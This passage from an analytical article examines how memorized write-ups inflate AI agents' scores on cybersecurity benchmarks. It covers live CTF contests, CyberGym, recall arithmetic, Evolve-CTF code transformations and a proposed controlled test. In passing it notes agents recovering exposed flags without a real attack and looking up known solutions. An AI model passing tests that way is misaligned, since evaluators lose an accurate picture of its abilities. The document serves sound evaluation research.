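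The two averages agree with the results for the individual pairings. The paper's intermediate figure of 7.1% for GPT-4.1's live average differs from the 7.4% implied by the results for its two agents, but this does not affect the conclusion. The small number of live solves matters more, since the percentages imply that each pairing solved between 9 and 17 of 176 live challenges. The contests were also too short for the researchers to repeat the runs and estimate how much the results vary.

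Memorization could explain the gap, but the live challenges may also have been harder. All three models' training data extended beyond 2023, the year of the newest challenges in the benchmark, and many of the solutions were public by then. As for difficulty, CTFtime, a website that tracks competitions, gives each event a weight based on participation, results and a community vote. The live contests had an average weight of 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the older ones. The researchers call the two sets broadly comparable but acknowledge that the live contests were harder by this measure and that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination.

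The weights also vary widely around the average. Three of the live contests had weights of about 25, while the other two had 55 and 69. Each weight describes a whole contest rather than the individual challenges in it, and agents are much better at some kinds of challenge than others. On NYU CTF Bench, their average success rate ranged from 4.8% in forensics (recovering evidence from files and disk images) to 26.7% in the miscellaneous category. A different mix of categories could therefore produce part of the gap even if no model had memorized anything.

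The researchers tried to isolate the effect of memorization with a second test on the old challenges. They told GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rely only on their own reasoning and not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the assignment. Together the models solved 35 of 360 cases, compared with 49 without the instruction, a relative drop of 29%. The researchers take this as a sign that a significant part of the original score came from memorized solutions.

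This is weak evidence. A model cannot reliably set aside what it learned in training, and telling it to avoid prior knowledge may also discourage it from using general security knowledge that it needs. The difference is only 14 solves, and if the two sets of runs were independent samples, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) overstates the result. It reports 71 "memorization events" and a 29% drop after removing them, but the 71 events were lookups by the agent that had web search, and the drop comes from this separate prompt experiment.

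The gap also does not show how much randomization would be enough. In a live challenge the flag, names, vulnerability and layout are all new, so the change is at least as large as at level 4. If memorization explains the gap, the models may have been recalling flags, which level 1 would prevent, or whole methods, which only level 3 or 4 would prevent.

Live contests are nevertheless a serious alternative to generated environments, and they do not require the evaluator to build anything. People design the challenges, so a contest can include the rare flaws and surprising combinations that a generator soon runs out of. Contests also allow comparison with humans. In UIUCTF, for example, GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA placed 335th among 985 teams.

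The evaluator does not control what a live contest tests or how hard it is, and each contest takes place only once. Models that enter the same contest face the same new challenges, so their scores are comparable, but a model released a month later has to enter a different contest or attempt the old challenges after the write-ups have appeared. With a generator, the evaluator can keep an instance private and give it to the later model too. The researchers recommend relying mainly on live tests and using fixed benchmarks as secondary evidence.

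### Before and after the training cutoff

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi et al., 2025) also compared old and new tasks, but found little sign of contamination. The benchmark contains 1,507 vulnerabilities that Google's automated testing service found in 188 open-source projects. In the main version of the test, an agent receives a short description of a vulnerability and the program's unrepaired code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. The input passes if it crashes the unrepaired program but not the repaired one.

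For each model, Wang and colleagues divided the vulnerabilities into those disclosed before the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, and those disclosed after it. A model that depends on memorized solutions should do worse on the second group. They applied two standard statistical tests to the difference, and the table gives the results of one, Fisher's exact test. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the cutoff had no effect.

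| Model | Solved, before cutoff | Solved, after cutoff | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 169 of 1,419 (11.9%) | 11 of 88 (12.5%) | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 133 of 1,365 (9.7%) | 8 of 142 (5.6%) | 0.13 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 108 of 1,394 (7.7%) | 9 of 113 (8.0%) | 0.86 |
| o4-mini | 33 of 1,365 (2.4%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) | 0.77 |

Three of the four models did slightly better on the newer vulnerabilities, but none of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination had limited impact. They also argue that these tasks require complex reasoning that is not publicly available for models to train on. This is plausible because CTF write-ups explain the solution step by step, whereas the public record of one of these flaws may contain little more than a short description and a few changed lines of code.

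However, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, because the models solved only 4 to 11 of the newer vulnerabilities. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 7.7 points in favour of the newer group to 6.5 points in favour of the older one. Contamination could therefore account for more than half of its 11.9% success rate without producing a significant result. GPT-4.1's success rate fell by about two fifths after its cutoff, as contamination would predict, though chance could also explain the drop. GPT-4.1 is the only one of these four models that also took part in the live contests.

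Dividing tasks by date does not keep their difficulty equal either. Easier new vulnerabilities could hide an advantage from memorization, and harder ones could look like contamination. The older and newer groups also come largely from different collections. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 vulnerabilities, dating up to July 2024, from an existing dataset and gathered the 139 newer ones themselves. They applied the same kinds of quality check to both, but that does not guarantee equal difficulty. The newest vulnerability dates from 21 April 2025, so a model whose training data runs past that day has no later group for comparison.

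CyberGym has no flag to randomize, and renaming the server would not help, because a memorized input would work on any copy of the same program. Only changing the program or its flaw (level 3) would stop that input from working. Wang and colleagues' evidence suggests there was little memorization to prevent, at least in these models.

Their result is consistent with the gap between old and live CTF challenges, since models may have memorized write-ups of popular puzzles but not inputs that crash obscure software. But both comparisons use different groups of tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. Researchers who give a model both the original and an altered version of the same Cybench task avoid much of that problem, provided the alteration does not make the task harder.

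## How much variation is enough in theory

The protection a generator gives depends on how often a remembered solution still works on a new instance. Simple arithmetic with made-up inputs illustrates why a new flag may barely lower an agent's score while a new vulnerability lowers it a lot. The arithmetic leaves out much of what happens in a real test.

### A recall model

Let *r* be the probability that the agent recalls a solution that works on the instance in front of it. Let *s* be the probability that it succeeds without that help when recall fails. Its expected score is then

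*r* + (1 − *r*)*s*

The evaluator wants to know *s*. If *s* is 0.30 and *r* is 0.40 on the published version of the joinery test, the agent scores 0.58, nearly twice what it would score by ability alone. If new flags cut *r* to 0.30, because the agent had remembered only the flag in a quarter of the cases it remembered, the score is still 0.51. If the generator also chooses from 20 equally likely vulnerabilities, each with its own route to the flag, the route the agent remembers comes up in one instance in 20. This reduces *r* to 0.015 and the score to about 0.31.

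Recall adds *r*(1 − *s*) to the score, so it raises weak agents' scores most. With *r* at 0.40, an agent with a true ability of 0.05 gains 0.38 and one with 0.80 gains 0.08. If all agents have the same *r*, their order stays the same but the gaps between them shrink. Agents with true abilities of 0.30 and 0.50 would score 0.58 and 0.70. But if only the weaker agent had seen the write-up, it would outscore the stronger one, 0.58 to 0.50.

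*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) cites research in which image classifiers scored lower on fresh test images but mostly kept their ranking. The formula predicts this when contamination is about equal across models. However, an evaluator cannot use a correct ranking to determine how capable one agent is.

The formula assumes that failed recall does no harm. In practice an agent might follow an outdated write-up until it runs out of attempts, and so score below *s*. Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) found a similar pattern in programming tests in *DyCodeEval*. They had a language model rewrite each problem with a new story, such as a bank or a hospital, while keeping the algorithm that solves it the same. They then trained small models on the original problems. Llama-3.2-1B's chance of solving an original problem within three attempts rose from 0.22 to 0.82, but its chance on the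 rewritten problems fell from 0.17 to 0.13. A model with three times as many parameters showed the same pattern. Stale memories could explain the drop, but the training may instead have damaged the models' general ability.

The result also shows that surface variation can sometimes do more than the joinery example suggests. Changing only the story removed the benefit of the leaked problems, apparently because these models' memories were tied to the wording. But a larger model might recognize an old problem under a new story, and an agent exploring a machine can look for the settings file it remembers. An evaluator therefore has to measure how far new names and flags reduce *r* for the agent being tested.

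### Variety that changes the solution

Developers often report how many instances their generators can produce. Entropy helps show how much of that variety matters. It measures how unpredictable a random choice is, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A choice among *N* equally likely options has log₂ *N* bits of entropy.

Suppose the joinery generator chooses independently from a million equally likely passwords and 20 equally likely vulnerabilities. The password contributes 19.9 bits and the vulnerability 4.3, for a total of about 24.3 bits, or 20 million different machines. But the agent reads the password from the settings file whatever its value, so only the vulnerability's 4.3 bits change the solution steps, and there are only 20 distinct problems among the 20 million machines.

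*DyCodeEval* uses 50 scenarios with 50 contexts for each, which gives 2,500 versions of every problem, or 11.3 bits of variation. All the versions keep the same algorithm, because changing it could make the problem harder.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) claim far larger numbers in *BeyondBench*, whose software generates 44 kinds of reasoning task, from sorting lists to Sudoku, with more than 10¹⁵ possible instances of each. They calculate that even a training corpus of 10¹² problems would have less than one chance in a thousand of containing a particular instance. But the calculation counts combinations of settings and seeds, and two seeds can produce the same problem, so there may be fewer distinct problems. Even if the count is right, it only makes exact repeats unlikely, and a model that has learned to sort lists from other examples can sort a list it hasn't seen.

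The contamination survey by Chen and colleagues proposes two measures of repetition. The first, the collision rate, is the average overlap between two versions of a generated test. The second is the number of new versions someone would have to generate before, together, they contained everything in an existing version. Both measures depend on what counts as a match. Two joinery machines almost never match if the evaluator compares every detail, including the password, but one pair in 20 matches if she compares only the routes.

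*VAST* (Wan, 2026) applies this distinction to security tests. It puts a multi-step business workflow in front of a known kind of flaw. To avoid "skin-swapping inflation", in which an old flaw in a new industry is counted as a new task, Wan counts each layer separately. VAST retains 109 basic attack paths from 37,990 source records, sorts them into 72 families and 81 topics, and renders them as 1,387 instances. Eleven of the families steal a secret key and sign a request with it, so counting those eleven as one leaves 62 families.

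Wan does not claim that even these families are structurally independent. VAST also changes surface details at every reset, but Wan gives no total for the resulting configurations because the software does not list how many values each field can take. A figure like 62 is much more useful for judging resistance to memorization than a count of configurations would be.

### How quickly write-ups cover the routes

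So far the agent has remembered only one route. Over time, more instances leak, and each new write-up may cover a route that was still unknown. Suppose that a generator chooses among *K* equally likely routes. One random instance misses a particular route with probability 1 − 1/*K*, and *n* instances all miss it with probability (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ. The expected share of routes that appear at least once is therefore

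1 − (1 − 1/*K*)ⁿ

The table applies this to 60 published write-ups. The 144 routes come from the earlier SecGen example, with 12 modules in each of two places. The 8,000 routes come from three ordered slots with 20 options each. The scores assume, as before, that *s* is 0.30 and that a remembered route works 30% of the time when it comes up.

| Equally likely routes | Share seen after 60 write-ups | Agent's score | Write-ups needed to see 95% |
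|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 0.50 | 59 |
| 144 | 34% | 0.37 | 430 |
| 8,000 | 0.75% | 0.30 | About 24,000 |

With 20 routes, 60 write-ups undo nearly all the benefit of changing the vulnerability. The score returns to 0.50, compared with 0.51 when only the flag changes. As a rule of thumb, covering 95% of the routes takes about three write-ups per route. An evaluator who publishes 60 solved examples to explain a 20-route test therefore reveals nearly all of its routes.

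*DyCodeEval* derives the same expression for the chance that later versions of a problem all differ from an earlier one. With 2,500 versions, 60 further draws have about a 2% chance of repeating a particular version. The chance that at least two of 60 draws match each other is much higher, about 51%. (The paper gives its formula for this as an upper bound, but it is a lower bound. Here it is within half a percentage point of the exact value.) A generator can therefore produce duplicates when only a small fraction of its possible versions have been drawn.

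Srivastava and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one item in a test has appeared in the training data. If an evaluator tests an agent on 20 of the 8,000 routes and 60 random instances have leaked, that chance is about 14%. When an overlap does occur, it would usually affect only one of the 20 instances, so it would change the score little. The expected share of familiar routes is a better guide to how far the score is wrong.

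### Uneven choices

All these figures assume that every route is equally likely. A generator may produce some routes more often than others even if it picks individual modules evenly, because its conflict and dependency rules exclude certain combinations.

If one of the 20 vulnerabilities appears in half of the instances and the other 19 share the rest equally, the entropy falls from 4.3 bits to 3.1, equivalent to about nine equally likely vulnerabilities. Even that number overstates the test's safety. An agent that remembers only the common vulnerability has the right route half the time, so *r* is 0.15 and the score is just over 0.40. Ten random write-ups would cover the routes of 62% of future instances, compared with 40% if all vulnerabilities were equally likely. After 60 write-ups, coverage would be lower than in the equally likely case, at 90% compared with 95%, because the rare vulnerabilities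 take longer to appear.

With many routes the effect can be much larger. Talwar works through the Zipf distribution, in which the second most common option is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. If the 8,000 routes followed this pattern, the 60 most common would account for 49% of all instances. Sixty random write-ups would include many repeats but still cover about 31% of future instances on average, compared with 0.75% if all routes were equally likely. It is unknown whether any security generator is this uneven, but the pattern is common elsewhere. In a collection of Reddit posts that Talwar cites, 1,000 of 3.46 million distinct words make up nearly three quarters of the text.

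Talwar also proves a limit that holds however uneven the probabilities of the choices are. With 20 routes, about 2,400 random write-ups are enough to be 95% sure of covering at least 95% of future instances. This is far more than the 59 in the table because the limit covers the worst case, while the table gives an average for equal probabilities. Fewer write-ups may also be enough, so the limit does not show that releasing 2,000 is safe.

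Wan reports how evenly VAST's attack paths are spread across nine broad categories. The entropy is 92.5% of its maximum. Two paths picked at random, with repeats allowed, share a category 16% of the time, compared with 11% if the categories were equal in size. The second statistic is more relevant here because the chance that a random write-up matches a random instance is the same kind of probability. But it describes labels on the source material, and Wan cautions that it does not show what the generated tests exercise. An evaluator would want the same probability for routes, along with the frequency of the most common route.

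### Partial recall

The recall model also treats memory as all or nothing. Suppose an attack has three independent steps and the agent completes each with probability 0.67, which gives the same overall success rate of 0.30. Remembering one step perfectly would raise that rate to 0.45, and remembering two would raise it to 0.67. The model would still set *r* to zero in both cases, because no complete remembered route works.

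This happens at level 3 whenever the generator changes the vulnerability on the joinery firm's web server but leaves the password in the same settings file. Changing one of the three steps removes the benefit of memory only for that step. To protect the whole score, an evaluator has to vary every step that adds much to the difficulty, but gains little by varying a step that every agent completes anyway.

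### An agent that knows all the components

An agent can combine partial memories from different write-ups. Suppose that each of the three slots in the earlier generator with 8,000 routes has its own list of 20 modules. The 60 write-ups cover less than 1% of the routes, but about 95% of each list. In about 87% of new instances, all three modules will have appeared in at least one write-up. If every remembered step worked and the agent could join them without trouble, its score would be about 0.95 instead of 0.30. This is an upper limit, since a real agent has to recognize each module and carry what it gains from one step into the next. Still, it shows that a large number of combinations protects mainly against an agent that replays whole solutions.

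Drawing a fresh sample does not remove this advantage. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) generates tests of whether language models decline to answer from faulty documents, and uses a theorem to support fresh instances. If each round of testing uses *m* fresh instances, the chance in each round that the observed score differs from the model's true average on the generator's output by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2*m*ε²). For 200 instances and a margin of ten percentage points, that chance is under 4%.

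The bound is valid, but the "true average" includes the effect of everything the model has learned about the generator. If the model knows all the modules and succeeds 95% of the time, 200 fresh instances will accurately estimate 0.95 but won't reveal the 0.30.

Muhamed and colleagues contrast this with a static test, whose error bound gets worse as "contamination drift" grows. They define this drift as the change in the model's average score between the original and current distributions of tasks. A model that had memorized only the published items could score perfectly on them with no drift, so this half of the theorem does not really describe memorization either. The practical advice to use fresh items does not depend on it.

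Researchers disagree about whether an agent that has learned the components is contaminated or competent. Srivastava and colleagues consider it competent, because they say that learning general strategies from similar problems "constitutes genuine algorithmic learning", which is what they want to measure. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 66,000 instances from one seed, its score on instances from another seed rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. On their account, the model got better at the tasks. The section after next covers how such gains depend on the number of training instances.

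There is a good case for this view in security, since professionals also learn known flaws one at a time and combine them. Talwar argues from a different direction that a transit company testing a chatbot should ask it what a monthly pass costs, even if the question and answer are widely available online, because customers will ask exactly that. More formally, he considers an evaluator who sees only a model's answers to questions that the developer may also have had. This evaluator can judge the model accurately only if a few questions make up most real use, in which case the memorized answers are the performance that matters. The same reasoning would apply to unpatched servers if most of them had one of a few dozen well-known flaws.

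Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) take the opposing view in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They count a training item as a duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the first is enough to solve the second, even if the wording is entirely different. Under this definition, a write-up of a vulnerability contaminates every instance in which that vulnerability is the only obstacle. The implications are less clear for three-step attacks, where three write-ups each supply a third of the answer.

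Their experiments give some reason for suspicion. They trained the language model Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Training on text that was only similar in topic barely changed the score.

The improvement mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalization. This evidence is weaker, partly because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark they compared with MuSR, close to the 24% expected from guessing, so that benchmark may have been too hard to reveal a moderate improvement. They also used science questions as the related benchmark for logic puzzles. But the gains on unseen items are enough to show that new instances alone do not separate skill at a task from familiarity with one benchmark's version of it.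 The training gain in *BeyondBench* is ambiguous in the same way, since better sorting and greater familiarity with the generator's questions would both raise the score on a new seed.

Knowing what all instances have in common may help an agent even more than knowing the components. Wan ran three models on 30 instances from ten families of vulnerability, all behind the same kind of workflow. Given only the basic description of the service, the models solved 12 of 90 cases. A general hint raised this to 14. When the prompt also explained the shared workflow, they solved 76. The models read this explanation in the prompt rather than in training, but a leaked description could have much the same effect on a later model. Anyone who learned the workflow this way would probably learn more about VAST than about breaking into computers, and varying the vulnerabilities would do little to prevent that.

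How much variation is enough depends largely on the purpose of the test. If the score is supposed to indicate ability on other networks, one check is to put the same flaws into a few environments that somebody else has built by hand. An agent that succeeds only on the generator's machines has mostly learned how the generator builds them rather than the flaws themselves.

To support claims about unfamiliar flaws, the evaluator can add some unpublished modules and report results on them separately. If 4 of the 20 modules in each slot are new, about half of the instances will contain at least one module that the agent cannot have seen. With only one new module per slot, about one instance in seven will.

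## Experiments that alter known challenges

Comparing a published challenge with an altered version that has the same flaw is a closer check for memorization than comparing old challenges with new ones, as *CTFusion* does. In the most thorough experiment of this kind on CTF challenges, changing names in the code had almost no effect on success rates, while heavier rewriting lowered them sharply. Neither result is good evidence about memorization, because both have other plausible explanations.

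### How Evolve-CTF alters a program

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock et al., 2026) describes Evolve-CTF, a tool that rewrites challenges based on Python programs. Its semantics-preserving transformations change a program's text but not what it does, so the same attack works on every version. In a Cybench challenge called Dynastic, for example, the player receives an encrypted message and the program that encrypted it. The program shifts each letter along the alphabet by a distance that depends on the letter's position in the message, and the player has to shift the letters back.

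Renaming replaces the names of variables, functions and classes with random programming terms or strings from several languages. The function *encrypt* in Dynastic would get a different name but keep the same arithmetic.

Four other changes insert material that does nothing useful. The inserted loops never run, though it can take careful analysis to see this. The inserted conditionals either add branches that the program never reaches or wrap existing code in error handling. The tool can also add unneeded functions, and comments that are either ordinary programming remarks or gibberish. A combined version uses all four changes, with less of each to limit the program's length.

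Obfuscation is more drastic. A separate program, PyObfuscator, renames everything, encrypts the text strings and compresses the code, so an agent has to unpack the file before it can read it.

Evolve-CTF can apply any one of the four insertions, all four together or none. It can also rename beforehand, obfuscate afterwards, do both or neither, which gives 24 versions of each challenge, including the original. The tool then runs the challenge's reference solution on each version to confirm that an attacker can still recover the flag, but this does not test whether the version is harder than the original.

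Honarvar and colleagues wanted challenges that models could already solve, since they would learn little from altering an unsolved one. They tried four models from 2025 on the Python challenges in Cybench and in InterCode-CTF, the benchmark of 100 picoCTF challenges. The models reliably solved 19 of InterCode's 20 Python challenges but only two of Cybench's 18. They then excluded five of the solved InterCode challenges that either contained deliberate syntax errors the tool could not process or lacked a working automatic solution, which left 16 challenges in total. InterCode is known to contain faulty tasks, and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024) also excluded some as unsolvable.

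### Success rates on the altered versions

The experiment covered nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Four of them also ran with their reasoning set to high, which made 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted each version five times, for 24,960 runs in total. In each run the agent could submit up to three flags and use up to 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

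The table gives the success rates for the original and eight of the altered versions. The last column is an estimate that leaves out three trivial challenges, assuming the models always solved them.

| Version | Solved | 90% confidence interval | Without the trivial challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3% | 98% |
| Renamed | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9% | 97% |
| Comments inserted | 97.0% | 95.1–98.9% | 96% |
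| Conditionals inserted | 95.1% | 93.0–97.2% | 94% |
| Functions inserted | 94.3% | 91.9–96.8% | 93% |
| Loops inserted | 88.5% | 85.4–91.5% | 86% |
| All four inserted | 64.0% | 58.9–69.2% | 56% |
| Renamed, then all four inserted | 55.7% | 50.3–61.1% | 45% |
| Obfuscated only | 28.4% | 22.8–33.9% | 12% |

In the three trivial challenges, the agent only has to run the supplied file, sometimes with a password, and the task description includes a hint or an explicit instruction to do so. Obfuscated code still runs normally, so almost every model solved every version. These challenges raise all the averages. Without them, the success rate on obfuscated code drops from 28% to about 12%.

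The combined insertions lowered the success rate by 34 points, twice the total of the four separate drops. Renaming seems to matter more in cluttered code. Alone, it lowered the success rate by 0.7 points, or seven solves out of 1,040, but the drop was about eight points when the program also contained all four insertions. The intervals for the two versions with all four insertions overlap, so this larger drop is less certain. Setting the models to reason more had little effect.

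### Stable scores after renaming

Honarvar and colleagues conclude that the models are highly robust to renaming. That describes the scores fairly, but the models could have achieved them either by understanding the code or by remembering the challenge. A remembered method would still work after renaming, as it does when a generator renames a server. The task descriptions also apparently stayed the same, so an agent could recognize a challenge before opening the code.

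A memorized flag would also still work, because the altered program does what the original did. These versions therefore vary less than level 1 of the scale introduced earlier. But the results on obfuscated code suggest that the models had memorized few of these flags. A model that had memorized a flag could have submitted it without reading the code, yet only about 12% of attempts outside the trivial challenges succeeded. This is not conclusive, since a model may not submit a flag that it has not confirmed.

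Milner and colleagues found that InterCode's flags were often easy to reach. For the median model, only 64% of the flags recovered there followed a demonstrated attack, compared with 86% on CTFTiny. Changing the variables around an exposed flag does not hide it, so models may have recovered some flags without understanding the challenge or remembering its solution.

Choosing solvable challenges makes the test even less sensitive. Suppose renaming had destroyed all useful memory and 97.3% was the models' true ability. By the recall formula from the previous section, they could have remembered a working solution 26% of the time and still scored only 98.0% on the originals.

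The 16 Cybench challenges that Honarvar and colleagues left out came from public competitions, but the four models used for selection almost never solved them within the token limit. If the models' training data included write-ups of these challenges, the write-ups did not help much. This fits the low rate of recalled flags in Milner and colleagues' logs, though newer models may have memorized more.

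### Falling scores after heavier changes

The run records suggest that the drop from 98.0% to 28.4% came more from extra work than from the loss of memorized solutions. Of all failures, 97.9% came from reaching the token limit and 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. Most of the rest hit a separate limit on messages. Agents ran 8,776 commands on the versions with all four insertions, almost twice the 4,440 they ran on the originals. They searched for security-related keywords and then read the surrounding lines.

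In one failed run on an obfuscated Cybench challenge, a DeepSeek model quickly recognized that the code was compressed, but its unpacking script contained a syntax error. The model had used most of its tokens by the time it wrote a working script. In another run, the script worked the first time and the model solved the challenge fairly easily.

It is unclear how many failures a higher spending limit would have prevented. On *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark in which agents find, trigger and repair flaws in open-source software, Claude Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 19.2% with a cap of $10 per task and 34.1% without one. But Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *Reveree* that raising the limit from $3 to $5 turned only 14% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures on reverse-engineering challenges (working out what a compiled program does) into successes.

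Memorization could still explain why a model reaches the token limit. A model that had been relying on a remembered solution would need more tokens once that solution stopped working, and might run out. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator has to make the same changes to programs that no model can have memorized.

For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) spent more than 5,000 expert hours building 19 private programs and a set of protections that make compiled code harder to analyse. With everything else about the build held fixed, the protections lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's mean score from 4.69 to 2.50 out of 6. Obfuscation can therefore nearly halve a score even when there is no published solution for the model to have memorised. GPT-6 Astra largely kept its score, but each point cost 1.5 times as much. A later model might likewise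 do much better on Evolve-CTF's obfuscated challenges than the 2025 models did, simply because it unpacks them more reliably.

Spence and colleagues also found that agents did worse when the compiled programs lacked function and variable names. Since the programs were private, agents must use names as clues to what code does, whether or not they also use them to recognize familiar code. This may be why renaming hurt performance more in Evolve-CTF's cluttered programs than in its short ones. Neither a drop nor a stable score after renaming is therefore enough to establish whether an agent had memorized a challenge.

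Small changes to code can also alter models' answers for reasons that have little to do with memory or effort. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) tested two language models that classify functions as defective or not. Changes that preserved each function's behaviour altered the models' verdicts in 49% of cases, though some verdicts changed from wrong to right. The most widely applicable changes affected only whitespace, comments and dead code. Sensitivity varies between models. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) compared 23,144 functions with 48,182 equivalent rewrites and found that most models got worse at spotting vulnerabilities, but one, UniXcoder, lost only 0.1% on average. These models classify code in one step, so agents that can run the code and correct themselves may be less sensitive to such changes.

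### New titles and descriptions

Benkraouda and colleagues changed how the challenges were presented but not the programs themselves. They used 27 reverse-engineering challenges from picoCTF and 61 from NYU CTF Bench. Before changing anything, they gave the models only each challenge's description, with no tools, and asked for the flag.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges. It also produced seven partial matches, in which its answer shared at least four consecutive characters with the flag. GPT-5 and GPT-5.3 Codex had seven and five partial matches, respectively, but no exact ones. On NYU CTF Bench, no model produced an exact flag or more than two partial matches. The exact matches are good evidence of training contamination, but the partial ones are weaker evidence because flags often contain words related to the challenge, which a model could guess from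 the description.

Benkraouda and colleagues then took the challenges each model had solved, gave them new titles or paraphrased their descriptions, and ran the agents again. The table gives the percentage that each model still solved.

| Model | picoCTF, new title | picoCTF, new description | NYU CTF Bench, new title | NYU CTF Bench, new description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
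| GPT-5.3 Codex | 95% | 95% | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 95% | 95% | 70% | 75% |

Benkraouda and colleagues attribute these results to a mixture of real analysis and reliance on surface cues. But they ran each version once and had no control group of unaltered reruns, and an agent can fail a challenge it has solved before. If a model has a 75% chance of solving each of 20 challenges that it solved earlier, it will fail five of them on average when it runs again, even if nothing changes. The percentages for GPT-5 on NYU CTF Bench are consistent with losing six of 20 solves after the title change and five after the paraphrase, so chance failures could explain most or all of the drop.

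Scores also fell more on NYU CTF Bench, where the models recalled almost no flags, than on picoCTF, where they recalled some, which is the opposite of what we would expect from memorization. The larger drop may have occurred because NYU CTF Bench is harder and agents probably solve hard challenges less consistently. Evolve-CTF avoids this problem because the models attempted the originals five times under the same conditions as the altered versions.

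### A comparison from program repair

A better way to detect memorization is to make the same kinds of change to familiar and unfamiliar tasks. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with ordinary software bugs in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*. They asked seven language models to repair faulty Java functions, then rewrote the functions without changing their behaviour and asked again. To avoid confusing the models with unnatural code, they used only kinds of rewriting that people had rated as natural, such as replacing a variable's name with a synonym. Each model received ten prompts for each original bug and ten for its rewritten version.

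The bugs came from two collections. Defects4J is widely used and older than the models, so its repairs are likely to be in their training data. GitBug-Java contains bugs from 2023 and was designed to reduce that risk. On Defects4J, average success rates fell by between 4.1% (GPT-4o) and 16.0% (Llama 3.1). The drops on GitBug-Java were smaller. If rewriting had only made the code harder to read, it should have lowered success rates about equally on both collections.

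De Koning and colleagues also measured how well a model could predict the original text. Text that a model predicts very well is more likely to have been in its training data. Performance fell more where the original text was more predictable, as expected if it had been memorized.

The evidence is still indirect. Code may be predictable because it is conventional, and rewriting makes it less so. The two collections also contain different bugs, and GitBug-Java may not be new to every model, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in 2025. But two independent signs point to memorization, which is stronger evidence than a fall in scores alone. A similar test of Evolve-CTF would apply the same transformations to public and newly written Python challenges and check whether scores fell more on the public ones.

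### The missing direct test

These experiments all changed code or descriptions. None rebuilt a vulnerable machine with different credentials, services or connections. No published study appears to compare how agents perform on public SecGen machines and on regenerated ones, or to make such a comparison for any other generated network.

*CyberGym-E2E* compares vulnerabilities disclosed before and after a model's knowledge cutoff. With a $10 spending cap, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of the older ones and 18.8% of the newer ones. GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). This is only an indirect test because, as in the original CyberGym, the two groups contain different vulnerabilities, and nobody regenerated any of them. Honarvar and colleagues cite ICARUS, a 2025 system that randomizes InterCode challenges automatically. It might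 supply altered challenges for a direct test, but a test using InterCode's small tasks would leave out the network.

Spence and colleagues report that contamination inflated reverse-engineering scores in their controlled comparisons. They also argue against making local changes to public software, because a model may still recognize the overall design. This is a reason to expect surface variation will not be enough, at least for tests of whether an agent can understand an unknown program. Their argument applies less to tests of breaking into servers, where recognizing the software is part of the task.

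A direct test needs public machines, regenerated machines of matched difficulty, and models trained before and after the public machines appeared. Matching difficulty by judgement is hard, but an evaluator who controls the generator can use random assignment instead. Suppose she randomly divides the joinery generator's 20 vulnerabilities into two groups of ten. She builds machines from one group, publishes them with write-ups, and keeps the other group private. Later she rebuilds the published machines with new flags, hostnames, ports and credentials. She tests one model that finished training before publication and another that trained afterwards. The success rates below are invented.

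| Model | Published machines | Same vulnerabilities, new surface details | Private vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before publication | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Trained after publication | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The newer model does better on every group, including the private vulnerabilities, so part of its improvement is general ability. The older model cannot have seen the write-ups, so its three-point gap between the published and private groups shows that the published vulnerabilities happened to be slightly easier. Subtracting that gap from the newer model's 20-point gap leaves 17 points that the write-ups probably explain. New surface details remove only 5 of those points, while new vulnerabilities remove all 17, so in this example level 2 would be inadequate and level 3 would work. She could add machines with new layouts to test level 4.

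The subtraction assumes that a difference in difficulty affects both models equally. This is unlikely if one of them solves nearly everything or nearly nothing, so the machines should be moderately difficult, unlike Evolve-CTF's originals. With success rates near 50%, about 270 independent attempts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the 17-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 5-point effect would take about 3,100 in each group. Repeated attempts on one machine are not fully independent, and ten vulnerabilities per group is a small sample, so several templates would be better than one with many repeats.

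A late knowledge cutoff does not prove that a model was trained on the write-ups. The evaluator could ask it for the published flags without giving it access to the machines, as Benkraouda and colleagues did, or measure how well it predicts the text of the write-ups if she has access to its probabilities. She should also check the logs for copied answers and exposed flags, and report how many runs hit the token limit. Any name changed on the machine must also be changed in the task description. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) altered the code in 150 programming questions, and one of the researchers checked every question by hand to keep the code and the text consistent.

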